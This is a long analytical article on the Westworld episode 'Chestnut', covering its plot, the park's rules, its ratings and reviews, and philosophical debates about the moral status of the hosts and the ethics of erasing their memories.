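# "Chestnut" (2016), the second episode of Westworld

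## The episode, its story and the rules of the park

"Chestnut" is the second episode of *Westworld*, an American science-fiction western that ran on HBO from 2016 to 2022. The series' creators, Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, wrote the episode, and Richard J. Lewis directed it. The episode is set in a theme park, also named Westworld, that imitates the American frontier of old films. Human visitors, called guests, pay heavily to stay there among hosts, humanlike machines that play the sheriffs, outlaws, ranchers and prostitutes. A guest may shoot a host, sleep with it or follow it on a treasure hunt. Afterwards the staff repair the host, erase its memories and send it back to work.

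Nolan and Joy took the series' premise from Michael Crichton's 1973 film *Westworld*. In the film, two friends visit the park, one reluctant and the other quick to enjoy himself, and a malfunctioning robot gunslinger hunts the guests. Several reviewers, including GamesRadar+, recognised the two friends in William and Logan, whom "Chestnut" introduces. The gunslinger has changed more. SF Encyclopedia's *Westworld* traces the series' Man in Black back to Crichton's robot, but he is now a human who torments hosts.

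### How the park works

Each host follows a loop, a set course of events that it repeats until a guest interrupts it. The clearest example is Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter. Westworld Wiki's *The Original* describes her days in the first episode. She wakes, talks to her father Peter on the porch, rides into the town of Sweetwater and drops a can of condensed milk while loading her horse. On one day Teddy, a host who plays a gunfighter, picks up the can and rides home with her. On another, a returning guest stops Teddy in the street to hire him as a guide, so Teddy never reaches her, and the Man in Black hands her the can instead. In "Chestnut", William hands it to her. The loop allows these differences because hosts can vary what they do within set parameters (Doux Reviews, 2016).

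In the first episode, the park has about 1,400 guests and roughly 100 interlocking storylines, and the staff's figures imply around 2,000 hosts. If the staff withdraw one host, the surrounding story adjusts. Sweetwater is the mild part of the park, and a returning guest tells his friends that the "real demented stuff" begins outside town.

The staff give each host a build, a role and personality that they may later replace. Maeve Millay, now the madam of Sweetwater's brothel, was once a frontier woman with a daughter. The staff can also adjust a build while it is in use. They judge hosts by how often the hosts succeed with guests, and when Maeve's results drop in "Chestnut" they double her aggression. When that fails, they plan to withdraw her and replace her as madam with another host, Clementine.

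Guests can do more or less what they like to hosts, but hosts cannot harm guests "or any living thing", as Hollywood in Toto puts it. It compares this with Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Part of this rule is built into the guns. When Teddy shoots the Man in Black at close range, the bullets have no effect, and the Man in Black kills him with a single shot. Hosts can kill one another, and the storylines often require them to.

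Guests are less consistently protected from each other than from hosts. A guest's bullets don't injure another guest either, but Logan stabs a host through the hand with a dinner knife, and Zack Handlen, in The A.V. Club's *In its second episode, Westworld settles in for the long haul*, saw no reason why the same knife wouldn't work on a human being. emshort.blog's *These Violent Delights* (2016) asks how anyone stops guests from assaulting each other when guests and hosts look alike and the park tolerates assault. Hosts often don't step in. It also asks who replaces the windows and hoses down the blood between one day's story and the next. The episode doesn't fully answer these questions, and the rules are probably best taken as conditions of the drama rather than as a workable safety plan.

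### Wipes and the reveries

The loops depend on the wipe, which erases a host's memories. Dolores can greet the Man in Black as a courteous stranger because she doesn't remember the night he shot Teddy and dragged her into a barn. He has been visiting for thirty years and complains that she still doesn't know him.

However, Bernard Lowe, the head of programming, explains in the first episode that the staff purge a host's experiences at the end of every loop without overwriting them. A computer can similarly lose track of a deleted file while its data stay on the disk. Dr. Robert Ford, the park's founder, uses these erased memories in his latest software update, which gives hosts small gestures called reveries. Starry Mag's *Westworld* describes one in which Clementine touches a fingertip to the edge of her mouth as though remembering a kiss. Bernard likens the store of old memories to a subconscious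 and thinks these small gestures are why guests fall in love with hosts.

About a tenth of the hosts have received the update when a sheriff freezes and stammers in front of two guests. Theresa Cullen, who is responsible for safety, wants to recall all 200 or so updated hosts, but Lee Sizemore, who writes the storylines, objects that a recall would wreck them.

Peter Abernathy's breakdown is the more serious case. He finds a photograph in the dirt of his ranch, showing a young woman in a modern city. Hosts are supposed to be blind to such things, and Dolores looks at the picture and tells him, "Doesn't look like anything to me." Peter broods over it and then passes a line from *Romeo and Juliet* to Dolores: "These violent delights have violent ends." By the time of "Chestnut" the staff have retired him. Elsie Hughes, a programmer under Bernard, still cannot explain the breakdown. In every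 other case she has checked, the host reacted at once, but Peter went home and seemed to mull it over. She wants to recall the hosts who had contact with him. Bernard refuses, so Dolores stays in the park.

The first episode ends with Dolores swatting a fly, a sign that he may be wrong, because her programming should stop her from harming any living creature.

### The story of "Chestnut"

William, a cautious first-time guest, arrives with Logan, his colleague and his fiancée's brother, who knows the park well and wants to loosen him up. Viewers learn only later in the season that their visit takes place decades before most of the other events. Maeve begins to see flashes of her life with her daughter, which spoil her work at the brothel, and she wakes on the table while two technicians are repairing her. Dolores hears a voice asking whether she remembers, sees the street of Sweetwater strewn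 with bodies and repeats Peter's line to Maeve. At night she digs up a gun outside her house. The Man in Black rescues the outlaw Lawrence from the gallows, then kills Lawrence's wife, cousins and neighbours to find the way to a maze, which he believes is the deepest level of the park's game. Bernard questions Dolores in secret and hides an affair with Theresa. Ford rejects Sizemore's new storyline in front of the whole team and later shows Bernard a steeple in the desert that marks the site of a storyline of his own.

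The line from Shakespeare connects two of these plotlines. In HBO's official synopsis, which Westworld Wiki's *Chestnut* reproduces, Bernard and Theresa debate whether the fault in the hosts is contagious, and The Ringer (2016) took its spread from Dolores to Maeve as proof that it is. SF Encyclopedia describes the phrase as a trigger that starts rewriting the host's program, so that no host who hears it can return to full amnesia. That explanation draws on the whole season, whereas "Chestnut" shows only that Maeve stares at Dolores and that her memories start to intrude soon afterwards. Ford doubts that the photograph alone could have broken Peter. When he and Bernard discuss possible sabotage, he leans towards the simpler explanation that machines this complicated will fail in strange ways.

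### The title

The title has no agreed explanation. An "old chestnut" is a joke or story that has gone stale, and Culturess' *Westworld Recap* (2016) gives this as the most likely meaning. Building on that meaning, Kevin Wetmore argued in a piece for Fanbase Press that the park tells the same stories over and over to new customers, and that the danger begins when the stories start to vary.

Logos con carne's *Westworld* lists the colour of a horse and the actual nut as other possible meanings of the title. The blogger also found a memo on a promotional website for Delos, the fictional company that owns the park, about an event with the theme "Chestnut: Cultivating Seeds of Innovation", and half suspects that the writers didn't know what the title meant either. Brokebot Mountain's *The Chestnut* (2016), the page of a podcast about the series, cites another podcaster, Joanna Robinson, for the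 suggestion that the chestnut is Dolores's gun.

The "stale story" sense of the title fits the episode best, because two other parts of the episode involve repetition. One is the saloon's player piano, which works from a roll of punched paper and here plays "No Surprises" by the rock band Radiohead. Ramin Djawadi, the series composer, told the magazine *Vulture* that these pieces mark the passing of time and let viewers recognise a preprogrammed event. The other is Sizemore's rejected storyline, "Odyssey on Red River", which he presents as the summit of horror, romance and titillation. Culturess noted that it sounded like all the park's other adventures, only on a boat, with women still portrayed as sex objects and Native Americans as savages. Ford objects that guests come back for subtle details they imagine nobody has noticed before them, not for garish things.

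### Release and reception

HBO released "Chestnut" on its streaming and on-demand services on Friday, 7 October 2016, and broadcast it on Sunday, 9 October, opposite the second presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The broadcast also competed with a football game between the Green Bay Packers and the New York Giants. Vice observed that the early release looked like a response to the debate, since the first one had drawn a record audience.

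The early release is also the main reason two very different audience figures circulate. Cantor (2016), in *Ratings*, gives 1.50 million viewers, which covers people who watched the Sunday broadcast live or on a recording the same day. HBO preferred a total of 2.7 million. According to Umstead, in *HBO's 'Westworld' Nets 2.7 Million Viewers for Second Episode*, the network added 1.9 million viewers from two Sunday showings to 800,000 from its streaming platforms. The repeat showing accounts for about 400,000 of the difference, and streaming accounts for the rest.

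| What the figure counts | Viewers |
|---|---|
| Sunday broadcast, live and same-day viewing | 1.50 million |
| Two Sunday showings | 1.9 million |
| Streaming | 800,000 |
| HBO's total (two showings plus streaming) | 2.7 million |

On the narrower measure, the series had lost almost a quarter of its audience since the first episode, which drew 1.96 million. The drop is probably weak evidence of what people thought of the series. The third episode, which had no early release or debate to compete with, drew 2.10 million.

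Critics mostly liked "Chestnut". The review site Rotten Tomatoes counts 95 percent of 21 reviews as positive. The usual complaint was that it had less force than the first episode. Handlen gave it a B+ and called it "functional", an hour in which a series that had felt like an evocative film became more like a television show. His reservations were mainly about William and Logan, whose plot he found bland. He also thought Logan's promises of wonders beyond William's dreams pointed to a weakness in the series, which might be raising expectations it couldn't meet. GamesRadar+ also found the episode slower than the premiere, but thought it a brilliant showcase for Thandie Newton, who plays Maeve.

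In Uproxx's *‘Westworld’ welcomes new guests and revisits old traumas in ‘Chestnut’*, Alan Sepinwall was glad to have a newcomer who needs things explained. He could believe that some rich people would pay to shoot and rape machines, but he doubted there were enough of them to keep such a place open for thirty years. He also found it monotonous to watch the Man in Black kill when nothing could hurt him.

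The Ringer's critic had wondered whether the series was exposing the exploitation of women on television or merely adding to it, but after seeing Maeve's terror when she wakes, the critic began to think that Nolan and Joy knew what they were doing. TVLine's *Westworld Recap* conceded that feeling sorry for a robot is ridiculous in theory, then proposed a society for the protection of hosts.

Scott Tobias of *The New York Times* thought the biggest change from Crichton's film was the attention to the machines' point of view, but it led him to ask what a stay in Westworld exposes in the customers and how much of that they come to see. Two characters in the episode disagree on this. Logan tells William that Westworld will show him who he really is, while Ford tells Sizemore that the guests already know who they are and come for a glimpse of who they could be.

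## William and Logan arrive: does it matter who is real?

"Chestnut" follows the arrival from William's side, and Logan makes his promise near the end of it, on the way into the park. The two men come on a fast modern train. According to TVmaze's *Chestnut Recap*, Logan rates the attendant who takes William's glass a 2 by the park's standards. At the station, Logan goes off with two of the people waiting, and a host named Angela greets William.

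Angela asks William some screening questions, because the park doesn't want to give him more than he can handle. When he asks about an orientation, she tells him there isn't one and that "figuring out how it works is half the fun". She does tell him that guests start in the centre, where it is safe, and that the experience grows more intense the further out they go. Refinery29 also quotes her telling him that how far he goes is entirely up to him.

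In the dressing room, the clothes and weapons are all in William's size. He asks Angela, "Are you real?" and she answers, "Well, if you can't tell, does it matter?" He asks the same about the guns, and she calls them "real enough", though he can't kill the wrong person with them. Then she offers to help him change or to step outside. He asks what most people do, and she tells him not to worry about that. She says all the hosts are there for him, herself included, and starts to unbutton his shirt. William stops her with the excuse that Logan is waiting.

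The last choice is between a white hat and a black one, the old film symbols for hero and villain. William takes white and Logan takes black. Den of Geek's *Westworld Episode 2 Review* describes William as looking longingly at the black hats first, and suggests he may have chosen white out of obligation. William then walks through a door into what looks like a bar but is a carriage of the train to Sweetwater.

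### Two guests in town

William behaves in Sweetwater as he presumably would anywhere else. He apologises when a big man bumps into him near the station, and he goes to help an old prospector who falls in the mud. Logan scolds him both times. Logan has met the prospector before and knows that the fall begins a treasure hunt, one of many adventures that hosts try to draw newcomers into.

At dinner the prospector catches William's eye and comes over to their table. Logan tells him to leave, and when he keeps talking, Logan pins his hand to the table with a knife. Later, while Logan is in bed with three hosts, William tells Clementine that he has someone real waiting for him at home. She answers that real love is always worth waiting for, and kisses him gently. Near the end of the episode, William picks up the can that Dolores has dropped, tips his hat to her and leaves when Logan calls.

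Logan is right about the facts. The prospector and Clementine are both machines with something to sell. William knows this too, but he is polite to them anyway.

Nolan and Joy held William and Logan back until the second episode. Nolan told *Entertainment Weekly*, in an interview quoted by /Film's *Westworld Bits*, that they wanted to start with the hosts and "make it clear where our allegiance lies". Two bachelors, as in the 1973 film, then seemed the right way to show the park from a guest's side, because he considers the western "such an inherently male fantasy" (William is actually engaged). Viewers therefore hear Angela's question differently from William. He has known one host for a few minutes, whereas they have already spent an hour with Dolores and watched the Man in Black drag her into a barn.

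### What might matter

Angela's question has several answers, because the difference between a host and a person could matter to several things.

She may mean that it doesn't matter to William's enjoyment. If he can't tell a host's company from a woman's, he will enjoy the evening equally either way, and that is more or less what the park sells. But this isn't quite true even of William, because the difference matters to him even where he couldn't feel it. He turns Clementine down because the woman at home is real.

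If her question is about what she is, the answer plainly matters. William's ignorance doesn't change what she is, just as a forged banknote is still a forgery after it has fooled the cashier. Word on Fire's *The Philosophical Landscape of "Westworld"* (2016) similarly argues that tricking a guest doesn't change the fact that the staff haul hosts underground and program everything they do.

The harder case is how William should treat her. Spelled out, the argument would go something like this:

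1. William can't tell, from anything he observes, whether Angela is a host or a human being.
2. If he can't tell which of the two she is, the difference gives him no reason to treat her one way rather than the other.
3. So her being a host gives him no reason to treat her worse than a human being.
4. It would be wrong to stab or rape a human being.
5. So it would be wrong to do these things to Angela.

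Without the fourth line, which is easy to overlook, the argument would equally justify treating people like hosts. The park can't accept the third line, because guests pay both for machines that seem human and for the assurance that they aren't. If the difference didn't matter, Logan would have no excuse for using the knife.

The argument's weak point is its second premise. If two glasses look the same and one contains poison, the difference matters a great deal to someone who can't detect it. To save the argument, a defender has to claim that behaviour is the only evidence anyone ever has for deciding how a being deserves to be treated.

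### Behaviour as evidence

The idea goes back to the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator takes it for the person. Turing reasoned that nobody can observe another's thoughts directly, so we have to infer intelligence from behaviour. Hosts face a harder version, since they must also look and move like people. In the third episode, Ford recalls that they began to pass the test after the first year. His late partner Arnold wasn't satisfied, because he wanted to create consciousness and not just the appearance of intellect. In *The Party Scene in 'Westworld' Episode 2 Puts a New Spin*, Sloat objects that the test mostly measures how easily people are deceived, and adds that the park's guests generally want to be deceived.

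In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the ethicist John Danaher applies Turing's reasoning to morality. His theory, ethical behaviourism, concerns moral status, which a being has when others can wrong it for its own sake. Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that we already agree has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status. Otherwise, we must reconsider whether that behaviour was ever good evidence of moral status, even in humans and animals.

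Danaher leaves open what moral status ultimately rests on, and allows that it may be consciousness. But he argues that we only ever infer consciousness, whether in a spouse or a dog, from what we can observe, including brain activity. He asks the reader to imagine learning that their husband or wife of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. If the spouse is as loving as ever, he thinks it would be remarkably cruel to withdraw their moral status because of the silicon.

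For Danaher, one convincing performance isn't enough. A friend who limps into your office and sprints down the street the next day was probably faking, and his later behaviour exposes him. But the behaviour that counts is the kind that grounds our duties to others, such as recoiling from pain. A guest who stayed long enough would see the prospector fall in the same mud again, which shows that he follows a script but doesn't obviously show that the knife doesn't hurt him.

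### Copying without feeling

The usual reply is that a machine could copy the behaviour without experiencing anything. Philosophers illustrate this with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but lacks phenomenal consciousness, so nothing feels like anything to it. Favard notes in *The maze wasn't made for you* that the series never mentions zombies in its first two seasons, although the park's two inventors disagree about the same problem. Arnold treats consciousness as something no one can program, whereas Ford concludes that it doesn't exist and that no threshold separates humans from hosts.

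Danaher would treat a zombie like anyone else. He argues that we can't have a duty to act on a difference nobody could ever detect, and that nobody could confirm that something is a zombie, since no evidence could outweigh its behaviour. This seems right about what we can fairly blame people for, but it doesn't show that the zombie has moral status. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is sympathetic to judging machines by what they do, but accepts that opponents can still insist that moral status requires experience. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) assumes that an AI system can't count as a person without the right kind of consciousness, and holds that only a relevant difference can justify a difference in moral status. If so, a lack of experience could count against the zombie even if nobody could detect it.

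Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, raises a more down-to-earth objection that gives Danaher more trouble. We believe a dog feels pain because pain best explains why it screams and shrinks away when someone hits it. When a robot dog does the same, the better explanation is that someone designed it to. How a thing came about and what it is made of are also evidence, and Smids sees no reason to ignore them. Smids doesn't rule out robots that feel, and concedes that it may be impossible to build a machine that acts exactly as if it were self-aware but isn't.

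By this standard, William has fairly good reason to think that Angela feels nothing, since someone at the park presumably wrote her lines. The park presumably scripted the prospector's reaction to the knife too. But nobody designed Peter Abernathy to go home and brood over a photograph, and Elsie still can't say why he did. The difference in materials between hosts and humans also shrinks over time. Favard cites a later episode in which a technician tells Maeve that hosts and humans are "the same, these days", because the park now prints its hosts in organic flesh.

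### Acting without being sure

Perhaps William should just admit that he doesn't know. Gavaghan and King, in *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots*, quote Angela's reply and treat it as a reason for caution. They assume the robots have no inner life and ask whether we might still have reasons not to maltreat them. Cruelty to robots might make people crueller to each other, and someone who believes he is hurting a robot may be hurting a person. If we can't reliably tell the two apart, that may be a good reason not to hurt either.

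This argument doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, because the duty is to people. In Westworld, the argument's strength depends on the weapon. Shooting a guest by mistake does little harm, since the bullets don't injure guests, but nothing similar seems to protect a guest from Logan's knife.

William could also be wrong about the hosts themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that an imagined AI system called Antony merits moral consideration because it is plausible enough that he will be capable of consciousness, and that he would matter even if he weren't. On that view, a guest can be obliged to hold back even when he is far from certain that the hosts matter.

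Caution also has risks. Smids mentions that someone might risk their life for a robot that isn't worth it. Gavaghan and King worry that lifelike machines will manipulate us, as a robot dog might by seeming sad until its owner buys it an expensive robot brother. They think people may need to learn to tell the difference emotionally as well as intellectually. Clementine, whose tenderness is part of the service, is a fair example of their concern.

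All this assumes that guests can't tell, and "Chestnut" gives several reasons to doubt it. Soon after William asks Angela what she is, she counts herself among the hosts. He still can't see any difference, but he now knows there is one, and he remains courteous to her. At dinner, Logan guesses that William is trying to work out who is human and offers a cruder test, which is to shoot someone. This would work, because the bullets only hurt hosts. But it would also "kill" every host it identified, so it is reasonable only for someone who has already decided that hosts don't matter.

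Simply looking is much less reliable, as Logan learns in "Reunion", the second episode of the second season. In a flashback to before his trip with William, Angela and a colleague want him to invest in the technology, so they bring him to a party and invite him to pick out the host. He walks around watching people adjust a dress strap or clean their glasses, and eventually settles on Angela because she is "too perfect to be one of us". He is right about her, but everyone else in the room is a host too, which he realises only when they freeze.

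Viewers of "Chestnut" face a similar puzzle when Ford meets a boy in the desert who says his family is on holiday. Ford eventually orders him home and the boy obeys at once, which suggests he is a host, but Uproxx's Alan Sepinwall wasn't sure after watching the episode.

### Who guests are, and who they could be

William is kind to hosts he knows are hosts, and Logan is cruel to them. Logan would say that William hasn't yet found out who he really is. Sizemore thinks much the same about the guests, and his new storyline is supposed to help them find themselves. Ford rejects it. He thinks guests come to glimpse who they could be, and he tells Sizemore that the story reveals only who Sizemore is.

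The two theories disagree about what a guest's behavior shows. Logan thinks the park removes the penalties that keep people in check, so whatever a guest does there reveals a character he already had. Ford thinks the guest is trying something out. In his piece for Fanbase Press, Kevin Wetmore noticed that Ford's speech continues over the shot of William picking up Dolores's can. He took this as support for Ford, because a small encounter moves William more than any of Sizemore's spectacle could. This is a little generous to Ford, since Dolores drops the can as part of her loop, and whoever picks it up has taken the first step into her storyline.

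Logan's theory has a problem too. William isn't free of consequences in the park, because Logan, his fiancée's brother, is watching him the whole time. Sepinwall doubted Ford's flattering view of the guests, remarking that for most of them, the person they could be seems to be a sociopath.

In the last episode of the first season, as Fetchland recounts, the Man in Black tells Dolores that he is William, grown old. "Chestnut" therefore moves between two periods. William and Logan arrive about five years after the park opened, according to TV Tropes, and the Man in Black searches for the maze some thirty years later. Hosts don't age, and Dolores and Clementine do much the same things in both periods, so nothing on screen marks the gap.

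In an early clue, Logan says he can't wait to meet the man William really is, and the next scene opens on the Man in Black. DoomRocket's *Season One, Episode Two* immediately raised the possibility that William's story was a flashback to thirty years earlier, though Word on Fire still listed the question as open in mid-November 2016.

William's character after thirty years of visits to a place that lets him kill freely is poor evidence of what he was like on the first day. So the cut doesn't prove Logan right that the man in the white hat was a killer all along, though it seems to on a second viewing. Sloat describes a moral spiral that begins only once William is inside the park, and SF Encyclopedia says the young William was at first fascinated by the park's inner geography. That fits Ford's theory better, since the Man in Black was one of the people William could be. But Ford's theory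 would fit almost anything William did, including a long and blameless marriage, whereas Logan made a prediction that could have failed.

We can't decide between them from William's conduct on that first day either. Viewers had already seen the Man in Black hand Dolores her can just as politely in the first episode.

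## Maeve's erased memories and her waking during repair

In "Chestnut", Maeve begins to remember who she used to be. Her story starts outside the saloon, where she asks Dolores to stand somewhere else in case guests mistake Dolores for one of the women inside. Dolores answers with the line from *Romeo and Juliet* that Peter quoted.

Soon afterwards, Maeve is giving a newly arrived guest her usual speech about how coming to America freed her from her inhibitions, when she remembers a man attacking her with an axe. In the memory, she wears a farmer's clothes and has a small girl with her. The guest notices her distress and excuses himself, and Maeve doesn't seem to see him leave.

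The staff examine Maeve, find nothing wrong and double her aggression. Recaps disagree about who makes the change. TVmaze first names Elsie and later blames the programmers in the narrative department. Westworld Wiki describes a man running the session, and Elsie later complains about what "those morons" did, so she probably didn't make the change. It makes matters worse, as Maeve shoves the next guest against a post and the guest leaves.

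At the bar, Clementine admits she has been having nightmares. Maeve tells her to "close your eyes, count backwards from three, wake yourself right up" (quoted in Jezebel's *In Westworld, We Watch Hosts Discover Their Own Trauma*). Then Maeve's own memories interrupt her again. The control room staff give up on her and plan to withdraw her in the morning.

Elsie saves Maeve with a few small adjustments, which according to TVmaze include raising her emotional acuity. Elsie also notices that Maeve has some physical discomfort and books her a full examination with Livestock Management, the department that repairs hosts' bodies. Back in the saloon, Maeve charms a guest with the same speech that failed before. She and Teddy drink to their sins, and she points out that the victims of her sins at least survive. A drunken guest then shoots Teddy dead. Maeve wipes off his blood and later goes to bed.

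### The nightmare and the operating table

The next sequence looks like a dream. Maeve plays with her daughter in a sunlit field and washes dishes with her in their cabin. The girl is brushing Maeve's hair when, according to Culturess, the comb turns into a knife and warriors from the Ghost Nation, a tribe of hosts, are suddenly killing people around them. Maeve and the girl run inside. A warrior passes the windows on his way to the door, but the Man in Black comes through it. Maeve fires a shotgun at him, but it has no effect because he is a guest.

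Logos con carne points out that the raid outside has vanished by the time the Man in Black enters, and concludes that Maeve has slipped from one memory into another. It also dates his attack to about a year before the main events. If so, the nightmare combines two real events from different times.

As he comes towards her with a knife, Maeve shuts her eyes, counts back from three and wakes on an operating table. Two technicians, Felix and Sylvester, have cut into her abdomen to clear out MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists common antibiotics. Elsie booked this examination, which is unrelated to the plan to withdraw Maeve. The men are arguing, and when they notice she is awake, each blames the other for not putting her into sleep mode properly.

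Maeve grabs a scalpel, backs out of the room and runs, holding the wound closed with one hand. She comes to a glass room in another part of the complex, where workers are hosing down the naked bodies of damaged hosts. Teddy is there, with the wounds she saw him receive in the saloon. Felix and Sylvester catch up with her, sedate her and take her back before anyone notices. They keep quiet about what happened.

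Thandiwe Newton, then credited as Thandie, compared the scene with botched executions. In remarks to The Hollywood Reporter, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Thandie Newton compares Maeve's surgical procedure scene in Westworld episode 2*, she said that every execution she read about seemed to have gone wrong, although the method was supposed to be humane. One man took almost an hour to die. She thought people needed to reconsider the word "humane". Sleep mode raises the same doubt, because the humane treatment of hosts during surgery depends on two bored men remembering to use it.

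### Why a host needs nightmares

During the session, Elsie's assistant asks her whether hosts dream. She says they don't, explaining that dreams are mostly memories and that the park would be in serious trouble if hosts remembered what guests do to them. But the staff give hosts the *concept* of dreams, especially nightmares, in case somebody forgets to wipe a host after maintenance.

If a host is left with a memory of a bright room and a stranger holding a blade, it can dismiss the memory as a nightmare, and other hosts will support that explanation, as Maeve does for Clementine. A host who had never heard of nightmares might conclude that the scene was real. Favard calls dreams the lie that the park's storytellers use to explain away anything that might break the hosts' illusion. The staff send hosts to sleep by wishing them "a deep and dreamless slumber".

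If Elsie is right, Clementine's nightmares can't be dreams either. Logos con carne raises the possibility that they are part of her loop. Or she may be remembering something too, which wouldn't be very surprising in a host who has the reveries.

The idea of nightmares works as a safeguard only if the host lets the nightmare pass and dismisses it in the morning. Maeve instead counts herself out of a memory that she takes for a dream, and wakes in an operating room, the kind of place the safeguard was meant to hide. By her own test the room must be real, since she got there by waking up. The staff use the same count. Elsie ends her session by telling Maeve that she will wake in three, two, one, and the next shot is of the saloon. Maeve may have learned this from the staff, though the episode never establishes this.

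Mario Verdicchio, who writes on the philosophy of computing, asks why Maeve can't tell recall from perception, when a security system can distinguish last year's footage from what its cameras are filming now. Elsie's safeguard suggests that the confusion suits the park, because a host who could see that an image was a record, with a date and a place attached, could never mistake it for a dream. This helps explain why the staff might want the confusion, but it is less help in explaining how they produce it. Hosts do seem to keep some kind of records, since earlier in the episode Dolores confirms to Bernard that she remembers their last conversation, and he tells her to delete the present one from her logs. Perhaps hosts can consult such records only when staff ask them to.

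Verdicchio also asks why a machine would hold a grudge unless someone had built it to. A machine can record a fault without resenting anyone. In "Chestnut", Maeve shows terror but no obvious grudge, and the park built that terror into her because a frontier mother indifferent to her daughter's death would spoil the story. Once the writers have given Maeve that attachment and the ability to recognise a face, she may develop resentment without anyone programming it separately.

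Verdicchio wonders whether the staff could make hosts content with their treatment. They probably could, given how easily they adjust Maeve's aggression and emotions. But many guests come for victims who plead and fight back, and a contented victim would do neither convincingly. Erasing memories suits the park's business better, because Maeve can be terrified in the evening and welcoming the next day.

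### Whose achievement is it?

Favard treats memory as the first step towards consciousness in the series. He takes this from Arnold, who tells Dolores that the path runs from memory to improvisation, self-interest and finally the centre of the maze. Maeve's memories give her a past longer than her loop and an attachment to a child who is not part of her current role.

Favard connects this with the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Access consciousness is, roughly, having information available to use, including information about oneself. Maeve gains more of it when her memories return, but their return alone doesn't show that she has phenomenal consciousness, since a philosophical zombie could also recover its memories.

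In the sixth episode, "The Adversary", Felix discovers that somebody has already modified Maeve. In the finale, Bernard tells her that one of these changes lets her wake from sleep mode. He shows her a tablet that presents her whole rebellion as a planned storyline, with steps such as "recruit" and "coerce", but she refuses to believe him.

On a first viewing of "Chestnut", Maeve seems to wake herself with a trick. The finale shows that someone else wrote the code that let her wake, so the trick may have done nothing. Dolores's line may have triggered that code. Favard compares their exchange outside the saloon to the activation of a sleeper agent in *Battlestar Galactica*, another series about machines that pass for people.

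This disclosure means that Maeve's waking was not her own doing, but it is less clear that the same is true of what she does next. A plan for escaping the park hardly required her to run bleeding through the corridors until two technicians caught her. Nobody credits a patient with waking during an operation, or thinks the ordeal matters less because the anaesthetist caused it. The disclosure makes the scene less of a triumph for Maeve, but she is still harmed in it.

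In Favard's reading, Maeve first acts freely at the end of the season, when she is about to leave by train but sees a mother with her daughter and turns back to look for her own. Nolan and Joy stressed this choice in interviews. Maeve could make it only because she had begun, in "Chestnut", to remember her daughter.

### Does forgetting make it less bad?

Suppose that Maeve really does feel the incision and the fear. If the staff then wipe her, have they made the harm any smaller?

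In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Consciousness, memory and value*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd described two reactions people have to the first episode. One is relief that a mistreated being can't remember its mistreatment, though he wonders whether even this is an imposition. The other is a feeling that it is wrong to deprive a being of memory, because without memory its life loses coherence and the long-term projects that give a life much of its meaning.

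Both reactions can be right, since the relief is about one terrible memory and the objection is about the ability to remember at all. A doctor who could delete a single hour of agony might be doing the patient a kindness. But the park deletes Maeve's memories of the field and her daughter along with her memory of the knife. Later in the season, as Favard notes, Bernard, Dolores and Maeve all say that the pain of grief is what remains of the people they loved, and that it should be cherished. Relief on Maeve's behalf therefore assumes that losing the pain is good for her, which she would deny.

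Nolan had already written about enforced forgetting in *Person of Interest*, his earlier series about a surveillance machine. The machine's inventor makes it delete itself every midnight so that it can't develop a self. The machine secretly hires people to copy its memories onto paper and type them back in the next day. When a hacker discovers this, she accuses the inventor of killing it every night. A memory wipe in *Westworld* is less drastic because it leaves the data in place, but the host still can't use those memories to plan a life.

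The philosopher Daniel Dennett presents a harder test of Shepherd's relief in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), starting with a real medical mistake. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles but doesn't stop pain, for a general anaesthetic and used it by itself in major surgery. The patients lay still, but afterwards they complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most were infants and small children. They accepted that the patients had been right only after a colleague volunteered to undergo a test under curare.

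Dennett then imagines adding a second drug to the curare. It doesn't change what the patient experiences during the operation, but some hours later it erases all memory of it. The patient would lie still and suffer throughout, then wake with no complaints. Dennett thinks most people would intuitively reject this as a substitute for an anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer.

If forgetting cancelled the harm, there would be no reason to refuse. People might refuse only because they dread the operation, and the drug can't erase dread felt beforehand. But that dread seems reasonable, which would be hard to explain if the pain weren't going to count. Dennett met people who said they would happily accept the mixture. He thought they had been misled by a philosophical theory that ties the mind too closely to behaviour.

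The second drug still has some value, since most people would presumably choose curare with the drug over curare alone, to be spared the flashbacks and the fear of hospitals. A wipe may help Maeve in the same way, by preventing the suffering that the memory would have caused her later, but it can't undo whatever she felt on the table.

Some doctors have believed that forgetting pain can undo the harm. In *Iatrogenic Torture*, Marks recalls asking about a sedative before minor surgery. His doctor admitted that sedated patients sometimes cry or shout during the injection, but reassured him that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen". Marks replied that, by this reasoning, no pain in life matters, since we remember none of it once we are dead. The doctor answered that the dead haven't forgotten anything, because only the living can remember or forget. The answer was clever, but it wouldn't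 help Felix and Sylvester, because their patient, Maeve, will soon be back at work.

Marks also suspected that an experience might have a lasting effect on someone who can't consciously recall it. This is almost literally true of hosts, as the reveries show. Marks's case also differs from Maeve's because his doctor let him decide whether to take the sedative, which he declined, while nobody asks Maeve whether she wants to forget.

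Dennett's case also raises doubts about the repair room, where sleep mode takes the place of the anaesthetic and the memory wipe takes the place of the second drug. The technicians, Felix and Sylvester, disagree about whose job it was to switch on Maeve's sleep mode, and their only evidence that it usually works is that hosts lie still and don't complain afterwards. Dennett's mixture would produce both results, so for all they can tell from the hosts' behaviour, others before Maeve have been awake during repairs but unable to move. Dennett thought there was better evidence for human patients, because general anaesthetics suppress a part of the brain that keeps the rest aroused. The engineers who designed sleep mode could perhaps check for something similar in the hosts.

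The wipe also makes the harm easier to repeat, since a host who remembered the Man in Black would run at the sight of him. So even if forgetting makes each attack somewhat less bad for Maeve, it may leave her worse off overall by allowing more attacks. Nolan saw a kind of strength in this. He told The Hollywood Reporter that a host in a later episode would boast, "I've died a million times," though a host would have to remember dying to say so.

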